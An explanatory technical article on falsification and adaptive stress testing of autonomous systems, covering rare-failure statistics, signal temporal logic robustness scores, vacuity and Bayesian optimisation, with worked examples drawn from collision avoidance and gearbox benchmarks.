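# Adaptive stress testing and falsification of autonomous systems

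## Testing systems that act over many steps

Adaptive stress testing and falsification search a simulator for runs in which an autonomous system fails. Engineers use them on software that makes a long series of decisions while its surroundings change, including collision avoidance logic in airliners, self-driving software, and lately AI agents that work through a task in many steps. Such software tends to behave well in ordinary conditions. Its worst failures often come from unusual sequences of events, such as a noisy sensor reading at the moment the car ahead brakes, and a tester who just runs the software repeatedly may wait a very long time to see one.

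*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) brought the methods together under one notation ("cyber-physical" means software coupled to physical machinery). *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026), a study of ship collision avoidance, still uses the survey's terms. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) shares three of its four authors with the survey. According to Penguin Random House's catalogue, it starts with sampling methods and goes on to formal ones within a single framework.

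### The set-up

The *system under test* is the software or agent whose failures the tester is looking for. The *environment* is everything it interacts with. A *disturbance* is anything in the environment that varies by chance and that the tester may choose, such as a gust, an error in a radar reading, or another driver's decision to change lanes. A *disturbance model* assigns a probability density p(x) to each sequence of disturbances x. Engineers either write the model from expert knowledge or fit it to data.

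The *simulator* advances the system and its environment one step at a time. At each step, the system observes the state of the environment, usually through imperfect sensors, and acts. A disturbance xₜ arrives, and the simulator computes the next state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, xₜ). The formula has no separate symbol for the system's action because Corso and colleagues hold the system fixed and include its behaviour in f. After the last step, the tester checks the *trajectory*, the sequence of states, actions and disturbances in one run, against a requirement. A trajectory that violates the requirement is a failure.

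With the system and the environment fixed, the disturbances alone determine the run. Searching for a failure therefore means searching for a disturbance sequence x, and an engineer who finds one can replay the failure if the simulator has no other source of randomness. The search has to cover the system and its surroundings together, since a requirement such as "the car never hits a pedestrian" depends on both. Testing parts separately is not enough because, as Sitorus and colleagues point out, failures can emerge from the interaction of subsystems that each work correctly.

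Most of the methods treat the system under test as a *black box*, something the tester can run and observe but not look inside. Sometimes this is because the design is secret. In the ship study, suppliers can contribute their parts as compiled models that hide the algorithms, and the program that steers the other ships toward a collision can use only what the interfaces expose. In other cases the tester has the full design but can learn little from it, as with a neural network of many millions of weights.

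### The wind-drift example

Suppose a craft tries to hold a straight course for ten steps. At each step the wind pushes it sideways by a random amount, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Pushes to the right count as positive. The craft makes no corrections, and it fails if its total drift after the tenth step is 12 or more.

This system is simple enough to calculate its failure probability exactly. Variances of independent normal variables add, so the total drift is normal with variance 10 and standard deviation √10 ≈ 3.16. A drift of 12 is 12 / 3.16 ≈ 3.79 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal variable exceeds that with a probability of about 7.4 in 100,000. On average, a tester needs about 13,500 random runs to find one failure. Nobody has such a formula for a real driving simulator, but testers can use this toy system to check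 any search or estimation method against the exact answer.

### Why random testing finds so little

Random testing means drawing disturbances from the disturbance model, running the simulator and counting failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, then n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs this probability to be 0.05. For small p, that takes about 3/p runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Conversely, after n runs without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n.

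For the wind-drift example, 3/p comes to about 40,500 runs. Planning for only the average of 13,500 runs is not safe, because a campaign of that length has a 37% chance of producing no failures. With 1,000 runs that chance is 93%, and the tester may well conclude that the craft is safe.

The number of clean runs required depends on which bound is used. Corso and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to give a bound in which the chance that the failure probability is p₀ or more, after N clean runs, is at most 2·exp(−2Np₀²). Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the fact that failures are rare, so the number of runs grows with 1/p₀² instead of 1/p₀. In the wind-drift example, this bound requires about 340 million clean runs for the same 95% confidence.

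Forty thousand runs of a toy example take little time, but road testing is much slower. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) uses New York's medallion taxis as a benchmark. The 13,437 cars drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes (death or serious injury) in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. By the 3/p rule, a self-driving car would have to cover about 400 million miles without a critical crash to show that it is at least as safe. The entire taxi fleet would take five months to drive that far, and the calculation assumes that the test miles are representative, that crashes are independent, and that the software doesn't change during testing.

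Under the rule of three, the amount of failure-free testing required depends on the accepted failure rate. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites accepted rates of 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft. Testing a robot on 30,000 items is feasible, but an aircraft would need three billion flight hours, which is more than 340,000 years in the air.

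Testers can't avoid relying on chance by trying every trajectory, because there are too many. If the environment has just two choices at each of fifty steps, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, trajectories, and running them all at a million per second would take about 36 years. Real disturbances are continuous, so they can't be listed completely at all. This obstacle is different from rarity. A large space rules out enumeration, but it doesn't by itself make random testing harder, because the number of runs needed depends only on p. The wind-drift example has infinitely many trajectories, yet 40,500 runs will probably turn up a failure. He and colleagues call the two obstacles the curse of dimensionality and the curse of rarity, and both arise when testing a self-driving car in traffic.

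Random testing wastes information. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* (2026), from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, uses the example of one car following another. Nothing happens under most combinations of speed and distance, so nearly all the test runs are uneventful. The interesting cases are at the edge of safe following distance, where one hard brake by the car ahead causes a collision. A tester who records only "no crash" treats a run that missed by ten centimetres the same as one that missed by fifty metres. Guided methods use that difference to choose the next disturbances, for instance through a *robustness score*, a number for how much a run satisfied the requirement.

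### Any failure, the likeliest failure, or the rate of failure

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks, and a method that is good at one can be useless for another.

*Falsification* is the search for any disturbance sequence whose trajectory violates the requirement. It suits engineers who are still developing a system and want to find and fix unforeseen failure modes. It can be done without a disturbance model, which helps when no good one is available, but the search may then return an absurdly unlikely failure. In the wind-drift example, a single push of 12 followed by nine steps of still air is a valid counterexample, but a standard normal variable reaches 12 with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³³, which is too small to matter in practice.

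*Most-likely-failure analysis* adds the disturbance model back in and searches for the sequence with the highest density p(x) among all those that lead to failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the article that sets out the reinforcement learning approach, argues for this because some systems will always have failures. A car in traffic, for example, cannot avoid every collision that other people might cause. Showing that a failure exists then adds nothing new, and the people who decide what to fix, or whether to accept the remaining risk, want to know which failures are most likely.

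*Failure probability estimation* computes the chance that a run drawn from the disturbance model ends in failure. Certification bodies need this number because acceptance thresholds, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, are rates, and a set of counterexamples does not give a rate. When failures are rare, the usual method is *importance sampling*, which draws failures more often than the disturbance model would and weights the results to correct for this.

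The most likely failure and the failure rate are both only as accurate as the disturbance model. In the wind-drift example, raising the standard deviation of each push from 1 to 1.1 increases the failure probability from 7.4 to about 28 in 100,000. The independence assumption matters far more. If the wind were steady, with one random push repeated ten times, the craft would fail whenever that push reached 1.2. This happens in 11.5% of runs, over 1,500 times the original rate, even though each push still follows the same standard normal distribution. A tester who fitted the model to individual gusts without checking whether gusts persist would miss this. DNV therefore treats any bound from such testing as conditional on the simulator and the assumed operating conditions. He et al. add that the gap between simulation and reality can make a system look safer than it is.

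In a post on the Stanford AI Lab blog, Anthony Corso, the survey's first author, lists as an open problem how confident we can be that a system is safe when a search finds no failures. For random testing, we can use the 3/n bound, but it holds only for runs drawn from the disturbance model, and a guided search deliberately draws from a different distribution. Ten thousand guided runs without a failure may well be better evidence of safety than ten thousand random ones, but only if the search is good at finding failures, and we can't tell that from the lack of failures alone.

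One partial substitute is *coverage*, a measure of how thoroughly the tests fill the space of possibilities. One such measure, dispersion, is the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no test. The number of tests needed to fill the space of disturbance sequences grows quickly. A grid with ten values for each of the ten wind pushes has ten billion points. Testers can cover the states of the environment instead, but many of those states may be unreachable under any disturbance, which makes full coverage impossible. Corso and colleagues report a workaround, which is to stop once further tests barely raise the coverage. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't give a failure probability, and the tests can still miss a small failure region.

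### Proof instead of sampling

*Formal verification* either proves that every behaviour of a model meets the requirement or produces a counterexample, but it needs a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that a proof covers all inputs in a region, whereas a test checks only one. They also note that the problem is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation, so complete methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Memory is another limit, since the weights alone take about 4 gigabytes for one hidden layer of 262,144 units with 4,096 inputs. At the field's annual contest, tools earn 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th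 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem, even though the networks are verified on their own, without traffic, weather or a pilot. Where the model is small enough, proof does work on systems that act over time. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) revisits a theorem about ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's next-generation collision avoidance system, which advises pilots to climb or descend. If the encounter starts in a region where the current advisory is safe, and the system issues new advisories only where they are safe, the aircraft never collide. The theorem applies to a mathematical model of the encounter and depends on assumptions such as how quickly the pilot reacts.

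## What counts as a failure, and how close a run came to one

If a search program receives only a pass or fail result for each run, it can't distinguish a near miss from an uneventful run, so it has nothing to guide it until it finds its first failure. With a graded measure, a number that shrinks as a run gets closer to failing, the program can keep the changes that lowered the number and discard the rest.

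Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, measured how much a graded score helps the search. They ran the same search program with different scores on a simulated automatic gearbox, a common benchmark. One was the standard graded score for such requirements, and another was a constant score that gave 100 to every passing run and −100 to every failing one. The engine was required to reach 2,000 rpm within 40 seconds, so the program had to find a way of driving that kept it below that speed throughout. The program succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with the graded score and in none with the constant score, using up to 1,000 simulations per attempt.

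### Writing the requirement down

Before a program can compute how close a run came to failing, the tester has to state the requirement exactly. *Signal temporal logic* (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic set out in 2004, is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. The tester writes comparisons, such as "gap ≥ 10", and joins them with *not*, *and*, *or* and *if–then* (written →). STL also has operators for time, including G[a,b], which means "at every moment from a to b seconds from now", and F[a,b], which means "at some moment from a to b seconds from now".

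When one car follows another, let gap be the distance between them in metres. The requirement "for the first ten seconds, always keep at least ten metres" becomes G[0,10](gap ≥ 10). If requests can come only in the first five seconds, "after a request, respond within five seconds" becomes G[0,5](request → F[0,5] response). The request can be any condition. For example, the request could be a gap below 20 metres and the response a gap of at least 25, which gives G[0,5](gap < 20 → F[0,5](gap ≥ 25)). According to *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019), most requirements in industry have this trigger-and-countermeasure form.

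### From a formula to a score

The robustness score turns a formula and a run into one number. Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas originated it in 2009 for a closely related logic, and Alexandre Donzé and Maler extended it in 2010. The rules work from the inside of the formula outwards:

- A comparison scores its margin, so "gap ≥ 10" scores gap − 10.
- *Not A* scores the negative of A's score.
- *A and B* scores the smaller of the two scores, and *A or B* the larger.
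- *If A then B* means "not A, or B", so it scores the larger of −A and B.
- *Always* takes the smallest score in its time window, and *at some moment* takes the largest.

A positive score means the run satisfied the requirement, and a negative score means the run violated it. A score of exactly zero could mean either, because the score is calculated the same way for "above 10" and "at least 10".

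Suppose the gap, measured once a second from second 0 to second 10, is 30, 22, 18, 16, 15, 17, 21, 26, 27, 28 and 29 metres. The smallest gap is 15, so the run satisfies the ten-metre requirement with a score of 5. The request–response requirement takes more work:

| Second | Gap | Gap − 20 | Largest gap in the next five seconds − 25 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
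| 1 | 22 | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | −5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 17 | −3 | 4 | 4 |

*Always* takes the smallest number in the last column, so the score is 1. The request came at second 2, when the gap fell below 20 metres. The car did not get back to 25 metres until second 7, the last moment allowed, when the gap was 26 metres. If the gap had been 24 metres then, the score would have been −1 and the run a failure.

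A run can also pass because it exceeds a limit only after the required time window ends. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses the gearbox benchmark with the requirement that speed stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Full throttle for only the early part of the run gives a peak of 119.6 within the window and a score of about 0.4, although the car passes 120 moments later. Full throttle throughout gives a peak of 120.2 within the window and a score of about −0.2.

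### When one term hides another

Aircraft encounters show what information the smaller-or-larger rules lose. A *near mid-air collision* (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft are closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The requirement is that at every moment either the horizontal distance h is at least 500 feet or the vertical distance v is at least 100 feet. The score at each moment is the larger of h − 500 and v − 100.

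Suppose two aircraft pass each other 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically. The horizontal term is 1,500 and the vertical term is 50, so the score is 1,500. If the search finds pilot commands that put both aircraft at the same altitude, the score is still 1,500. If it finds commands that leave them 1,990 feet apart horizontally and 1,500 feet apart vertically, the score falls to 1,490, which counts as closer to a failure, even though the encounter is much safer. When the aircraft are 150 feet apart vertically, the vertical term affects the score only if the horizontal distance is below 550 feet.

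Zhang and colleagues call this the *scale problem*. In their example, a car's speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine runs above 4,000 rpm. The engine term can reach thousands while the speed term stays in the tens, and measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would make the mismatch sixty times larger.

Rescaling the terms, for instance by dividing each distance beyond a threshold by that threshold, changes when the score switches from one term to the other, but the score still depends only on the larger term. The aircraft 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically would then score the larger of 3 and 0.5. If the vertical separation stays at 150 feet, the vertical term sets the score once the horizontal separation falls below 750 feet, compared with 550 feet without rescaling. Rescaling also requires someone to choose the scales.

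Zhang and colleagues keep the terms separate. In each round their program picks one term and tries to lower it, favouring the term whose score has fallen by the larger fraction so far. A fraction has no units, so the terms' scales don't affect the choice. An "or" requirement fails only when both terms are below zero at the same moment, so the program scores the chosen term only when the other is already below zero. In the aircraft case, it would score the vertical margin only while the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. The method therefore needs each term to be easy to violate on its own. If the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally, the program can't score the vertical margin. Zhang and colleagues report that changing the units made almost no difference to their results, but their algorithms handle only requirements of the form "always A and B" or "always A or B".

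### Plain distance between aircraft

Testers can also define their own *miss distance* without using the formula. *Adaptive Stress Testing* uses the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point, on the grounds that it falls as the paths get closer and is smallest at a near mid-air collision (NMAC). This distance depends on both horizontal and vertical separation, so neither can completely hide the other.

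The second half of that argument is not quite right, because the NMAC zone is a flat disc 1,000 feet across and 200 feet high, while the points within a given distance of an aircraft form a sphere. Two aircraft 450 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet vertically are in an NMAC at a distance of 459 feet, but two aircraft directly above one another and 120 feet apart are not. Any distance below 100 feet is an NMAC, any distance above 510 feet is not, and a distance in between can be either. Dividing the horizontal separation by 500 and the vertical by 100 before computing the distance doesn't fix this, since the NMAC then comes out at 1.27 and the other pair at 1.20.

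The damage is limited because *Adaptive Stress Testing* checks for an NMAC separately and gives a fixed reward when one occurs, so the search never counts the pair at 120 feet as a failure. The distance measure is more likely to waste runs. For aircraft 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet apart vertically, losing 31 feet of vertical separation is enough for an NMAC but cuts the distance by only 8 feet. Closing the horizontal gap completely cuts it by 338 feet but produces no NMAC. Far from the NMAC zone, altitude hardly affects the distance. At a horizontal separation of 2,000 feet, removing a vertical separation of 150 feet shortens the distance by less than 6 feet.

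### Adding the margins instead

Eddeland and colleagues tested *additive semantics*, a score that records separately whether a run satisfied the requirement and by how much. When both parts of an "or" hold, with margins x and y, the combined margin is x + y. When both parts of an "and" hold, it is 1/(1/x + 1/y), which depends more on the smaller margin.

Applied to the NMAC requirement, this ranks the difficult pairs correctly. The aircraft 120 feet apart vertically pass by 20, and those 450 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet vertically fail. At 2,000 feet horizontally and 150 feet vertically, the score is 1,550, and losing 50 feet of altitude difference now lowers it to 1,500. But below 100 feet vertically, only the horizontal half of the "or" still holds, so further changes in altitude difference don't affect the score.

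Under this scoring, "A and A" gets half the score of "A" when A holds, although the two should mean the same, so writing a condition twice changes the search. Eddeland and colleagues conjecture that no score can respond to every term while also treating "A and A" as "A" and ignoring order and bracketing. They also construct a run that comes very close to a violation but scores as safer than a run that stays further from one, because the earlier part of the first run had a large margin.

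The experiments don't settle which score to use. On an analogue-to-digital converter with a narrow input range, the standard score found a failure in 12 of 20 attempts and the additive score found one in all 20. With a wider range, the standard score found one in all 20 attempts and the additive score in 12.

Graded scores did worse than a constant score on a toy system designed to be difficult. The system fails only when both of its inputs exceed a threshold, and everywhere else its margin grows as the inputs approach the failure region. With the threshold at 0.9, the two graded scores each found the failure in 3 of 20 attempts, and the constant score found it in all 20. Eddeland and colleagues criticize earlier work for not including a constant score as a baseline. The criticism is fair, since a falling score is useful only if failures lie in the direction in which it falls.

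### Passing because the request never came

If the car in the earlier example keeps a steady gap of 80 metres, the gap never falls below 20, so the request is never triggered. The run satisfies the request–response requirement with a score of 60, far better than the 1 for the run in which the car recovered, but the engineer learns nothing about whether the car can recover.

Verification researchers call this *vacuous* satisfaction. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes it generally as a case where some part of the requirement is irrelevant to whether the system meets it. Here, the response could be anything. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers, which check a model of a system exhaustively, now look for vacuity as a standard step, but the hand-written checks that decide whether a language model agent has finished its task have no equivalent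 step.

To test a single run, *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) builds a second formula that is true when the request never comes, and counts the run as vacuous if it satisfies that formula. This simple test takes one more calculation on the already recorded run.

A run that violates the requirement can't be vacuous in this way, because a response can be missing only after a request. But vacuity weakens what testers can conclude from passing runs. Suppose a request occurs in one random run in 1,000, and 3,000 runs all pass. By the 3/n rule, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails. But only about three of the 3,000 runs tested the response, and three successes can't rule out, at the same confidence, a response that fails 63% of the time.

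A search can waste runs in which the requirement's trigger never occurs. Eddeland and colleagues multiply the trigger's score by a constant, which pushes the search to bring about the trigger before it tries to make the response fail. One of their requirements limits engine speed whenever the car is in fourth gear with the throttle between 45 and 50. With the lower of two limits, searches using the standard, constant and additive scores all found a violation in every attempt. With the higher limit, which is harder to exceed, searches using the additive score found violations in 19 of 20 attempts, while those using the other two found none. The additive score also changes how "and" and "or" work, so the multiplier may not explain all of the improvement.

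### Early, late and just in time

The standard score measures how far a quantity is from its limit, but not how far an event is from its deadline. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) gives the example of an airbag that must operate within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. If the signal is −1 before the airbag operates and 1 afterwards, an airbag that takes 1 millisecond and one that takes 9.99 milliseconds both score 1. Donzé and Maler added *time robustness*, which measures the time to spare.

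Akazaki and Hasuo combine the two kinds of margin with *averaged operators*. Their version of "at some moment within 10 milliseconds" averages the score over every deadline from 0 to 10, so the fast airbag scores 0.9 and the slow one 0.001. They also added "and preferably not before second 10" to a gearbox requirement, "never shift into fourth gear in the first 4 seconds". A run that shifts at second 6 now scores closer to failure than one that shifts at second 9. The search found a violation in none of 20 attempts with the original wording and in 17 of 20 with the new one.

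Averaging has drawbacks. A margin of +5 followed by −5 averages to zero, so the sign would no longer show whether the run had failed, and Akazaki and Hasuo have to keep separate positive and negative scores. The tester must also choose the extra window, which the requirement doesn't specify. On one of the hardest gear requirements, the calculation took about 0.6 seconds per simulation, compared with 0.4 without averaging. On a requirement about vehicle speed, where the score already varied smoothly, averaging didn't change the success rate at the shortest time limit (12 of 20 either way).

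### When failure has no degrees

A gear is either engaged or not, so the score for a gear requirement tends to stay flat at one of a few levels. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' tool, which uses a language model to choose the next input, found no violation of two such requirements in ten attempts at each. FReaK, which learns an approximate model of the system and searches inside it, found a violation every time, after fewer than nine simulations on average. A search can therefore find a failure despite a flat score, but it needs information from another source.

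Sometimes the score is flat because of how the requirement was written. Test engineers at Volvo write requirements as block diagrams that output 1 for a pass and 0 for a violation, so a score computed from that output has only two values. Eddeland and colleagues automatically translate the diagrams into formulas about the underlying quantities, such as engine speed and vehicle speed. The pass or fail verdict stays the same, but the score now also shows by how much a run passed or failed. They did this for 94 requirements on two models of electric vehicle parts. Some of the formulas had more than 300 operators, and few engineers would want to write those by hand.

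In other cases the system erases the evidence of progress toward a failure. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (Akazaki, Kumazawa and Hasuo, 2017) describes a counter that takes inputs between −1 and 1. It goes up by one when an input is within 0.2 of zero and otherwise resets to zero. The system fails if every input raises the counter. With six inputs, random testing finds a failure about once in 15,600 runs. The final count provides a graded score, but a wrong last input makes it zero however good the first five were. The score therefore can't guide the search toward better early inputs until the late ones are right.

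Akazaki and colleagues fix this with milestones. For each step, they add a requirement that the counter has already reset by then, and they record in a probabilistic network that the final failure depends on violating all the earlier requirements. The search can then reward partial progress toward the failure. However, this requires knowing the milestones, which may not be possible for a black-box system.

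If there are no milestones and no continuous quantity behind the verdict, *Adaptive Stress Testing* gives every run that doesn't fail the same large penalty. The scores of passing runs then differ only by how likely their disturbances were, and the likeliest runs are mostly uneventful. Until it finds a first failure, such a search has little advantage over random testing. An AI agent that either deletes the wrong database or doesn't is a case like this, unless the tester can name a step on the way to the deletion or has a second model grade how close the agent came. With a second model, the grader's mistakes become part of the score.

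## Falsification as optimisation over input signals

With a robustness score, falsification becomes a minimisation problem in which the tester looks for the disturbances that give the lowest score and stops when a run scores below zero. In most of this field's benchmarks the disturbances are *input signals*, quantities that vary throughout the run, such as how far a driver presses the throttle. A signal has a value at every instant, so the tester first has to describe it with the short list of numbers that an optimiser needs.

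### Control points

The tester picks a few moments in the run, lets the optimiser choose the signal's value at each one, and interpolates between these values, called *control points*. For the gearbox benchmark, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven control points for the throttle, each between 0 and 100, and three for the brake, each between 0 and 325, spread evenly over 50 seconds. One test is a list of ten numbers. A program turns the list into two signals, runs the simulator, computes the score, and passes it to the optimiser, which proposes the next list. This repeats until a run fails or the test budget runs out.

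The control points limit which failures the search can find. If the throttle points are more than eight seconds apart, no choice of values can produce a one-second tap on the pedal. The choice of control points can also matter more than the choice of optimiser. One gearbox requirement is that the car stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this requirement under two sets of rules in ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. When the rules left the shape of the signal open, random control points violated the requirement in one of ten attempts, after 923 simulations. When the signals had to stay constant except for possible jumps every five seconds, random control points violated it in all ten attempts, after 20.5 simulations on average.

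The recipe also assumes that the tester can fix the signal in advance. This works for a throttle but not for a camera, because what a camera records depends on where the car has driven. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues therefore search over descriptions of the environment and let the simulator generate the sensor readings (*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, 2024).

### Simulated annealing, the cross-entropy method and the standard tools

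*Simulated annealing* starts from a random signal and changes it slightly. The program keeps any change that lowers the score. It keeps a change that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that it lowers over time. A change that raises the score by 1 is kept 61% of the time at a temperature of 2, but only 0.7% of the time at 0.2. The search can therefore leave a local minimum early on and settles into one later.

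The *cross-entropy method*, which testers also use to estimate failure probabilities, works in batches. The program might draw 100 signals from a probability distribution, keep the ten with the lowest scores, fit a new distribution to those ten, and draw again.

Alexandre Donzé published the MATLAB toolbox Breach in 2010, and Yashwanth Annpureddy and co-authors published another, S-TaLiRo, in 2011. These toolboxes made this kind of search common. Both take a simulator and a temporal logic requirement, compute robustness scores, and run an optimiser over the control points. Four of the eight tools in the 2026 competition build on one of these toolboxes, and a fifth, Ψ-TaLiRo, is the Python version of S-TaLiRo.

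### Bayesian optimisation

Neither method builds a model of how the score depends on the signal. When one simulation takes minutes or hours, it can be worth using more computation to choose the next one. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a surrogate model, a fast statistical stand-in for the simulator, to the runs so far. For any candidate signal, the surrogate gives a predicted score and a measure of its uncertainty.

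The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, which treats the unknown scores of any set of signals as jointly normal. A function called the *kernel*, k, gives the covariance between the scores of two signals, and it shrinks as the signals get further apart. After some runs with scores y, the predicted mean and variance for a candidate x are:

μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

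Here m is the score expected before any runs, K contains the covariances between the runs, k(x) contains the covariances between the candidate and each run, s² is the variance of any noise in the scores, and I is the identity matrix. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) uses these formulas with m set to zero.

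Suppose that m is 5, the standard deviation before any runs is 3, and a single noise-free run has scored 3. With a common kernel, the correlation between two signals a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where the *length scale* ℓ sets how quickly scores change. Half a length scale from the run, the correlation is 0.88, so the predicted mean is about 3.2 and the standard deviation about 1.4. Three length scales away, the correlation is 0.01, so the predicted mean returns to about 5 and the standard deviation to about 3.

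An *acquisition function* turns these predictions into a choice. A common one is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, f*, counting zero when it doesn't:

EI(x) = (f* − μ) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (f* − μ)/σ

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose that after more runs the best score is 3 and the program compares two candidates. One is close to runs that scored about 4, and has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The other is in an unexplored area, and has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3.

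| Candidate | z | Φ(z) | φ(z) | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 4, standard deviation 0.5 | −2 | 0.023 | 0.054 | −1 × 0.023 + 0.5 × 0.054 ≈ 0.004 |
| Mean 5, standard deviation 3 | −0.67 | 0.252 | 0.319 | −2 × 0.252 + 3 × 0.319 ≈ 0.45 |

The program runs the uncertain candidate, although its predicted score is worse. That candidate has a 25% chance of beating 3 and could beat it by a lot.

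Expected improvement counts any new low as progress, but a tester wants a score below zero. A third candidate with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would have an expected improvement of 0.54, so the program would run it first. But its chance of scoring below zero is about 3 in 10 million, compared with about 5% for the uncertain candidate. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with an acquisition function that puts more weight on failures. It reports that the choice of acquisition function noticeably affected the number of simulations needed for some benchmarks.

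### Why more control points make it harder

A Gaussian process predicts a candidate's score only from runs near it, and with many control points, few signals are near each other. If every control point is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the length scale is 0.5, two signals drawn at random are on average a squared distance of d/6 apart, where d is now the number of control points. The correlation at that distance is exp(−d/3). With two control points this is 0.51, so each run is quite informative about a typical candidate. With ten it is 0.04, and with twenty it is 0.001. At such low correlations, the surrogate predicts nearly the same mean and uncertainty almost everywhere, so the next choice is hardly better than a random one. A longer length scale would raise the correlations, but it assumes that the score varies more smoothly, and scores built from minima and maxima often have kinks and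 flat stretches.

According to Ramezani and colleagues, one common variant of the method works in up to about ten dimensions. A competition benchmark in which five cars follow one another has forty dimensions, because its throttle and brake signals have twenty steps each.

An early remedy was to search a random low-dimensional slice of the space. Ramezani and colleagues report that earlier work using such slices found Bayesian optimisation comparable to CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary optimiser. But that work used a different slice for each example and gave no rule for choosing one. Many points in a slice also fall outside the allowed ranges, and the method moves them to the boundary, so it tests the boundary too often. This may have helped it find failures, which often lie at *corner points*, where every input is at its minimum or maximum.

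Ramezani and colleagues tested two other remedies. One fits the surrogate only within a *trust region*, a small part of the space around the best signal found so far. The other lets the engineer specify in advance where failures seem likely. On the hard benchmarks, trust regions did significantly better than traditional optimisers. Prior knowledge helped most when the simulation budget was small.

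### Combining cheap and costly simulators

Engineers often have a crude, fast simulator as well as an accurate, slow one. Shahrooei and colleagues model the accurate simulator's score as a multiple of the crude simulator's score plus a gap, and model the gap with its own Gaussian process. At each step, the program estimates how much running each test on each simulator would reduce the uncertainty about where the lowest score lies. It divides this by the run's computing time and picks the test and simulator with the highest ratio. If the accurate simulator takes five times as long, the program uses it only when the estimated reduction is at least five times as large.

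They tested the combined method on three small control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, and landing a spacecraft. It needed 10% to 24% fewer runs on the accurate simulator than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. On the lander, however, ordinary Bayesian optimisation reached a lower (better) average score of −0.55, compared with −0.36 and −0.49 for two versions of the combined method. On the pole-balancing task, random search came close to every other method, scoring −0.098 against −0.102 for the best.

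The experiment is easier than the real problem. The crude simulator was the accurate one with noise added to its readings or with some values rounded to two decimal places, and the fivefold difference in compute between them was an assumption. A real crude simulator may leave out the physics that causes the failure, and then the two simulators would differ greatly on the very failures the search is meant to find.

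### Building the signal in order of time

All of these methods choose the whole signal before the run starts. Other falsifiers build it piece by piece, choosing each piece based partly on the state of the run so far. This also reduces computing time if the simulator can save its state and restart from it. Trying a new ending from second 40 of a 50-second run then takes ten seconds of simulated time instead of fifty.

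*Rapidly-exploring random trees* come from robot motion planning. The program keeps a tree of the states it has reached. It picks a random target state, finds the nearest state in the tree, simulates a few disturbances from there for a short time, and adds the resulting state closest to the target. Most random targets lie in unexplored regions, so the tree keeps spreading outwards.

According to Elimelech and colleagues, planners like this suit requirements that a run violates at a definite moment, such as "never hit anything", but not requirements such as "complete the task", since every unfinished run looks like a failure until it succeeds. They also don't help with conditions fixed before the run starts, such as road layout.

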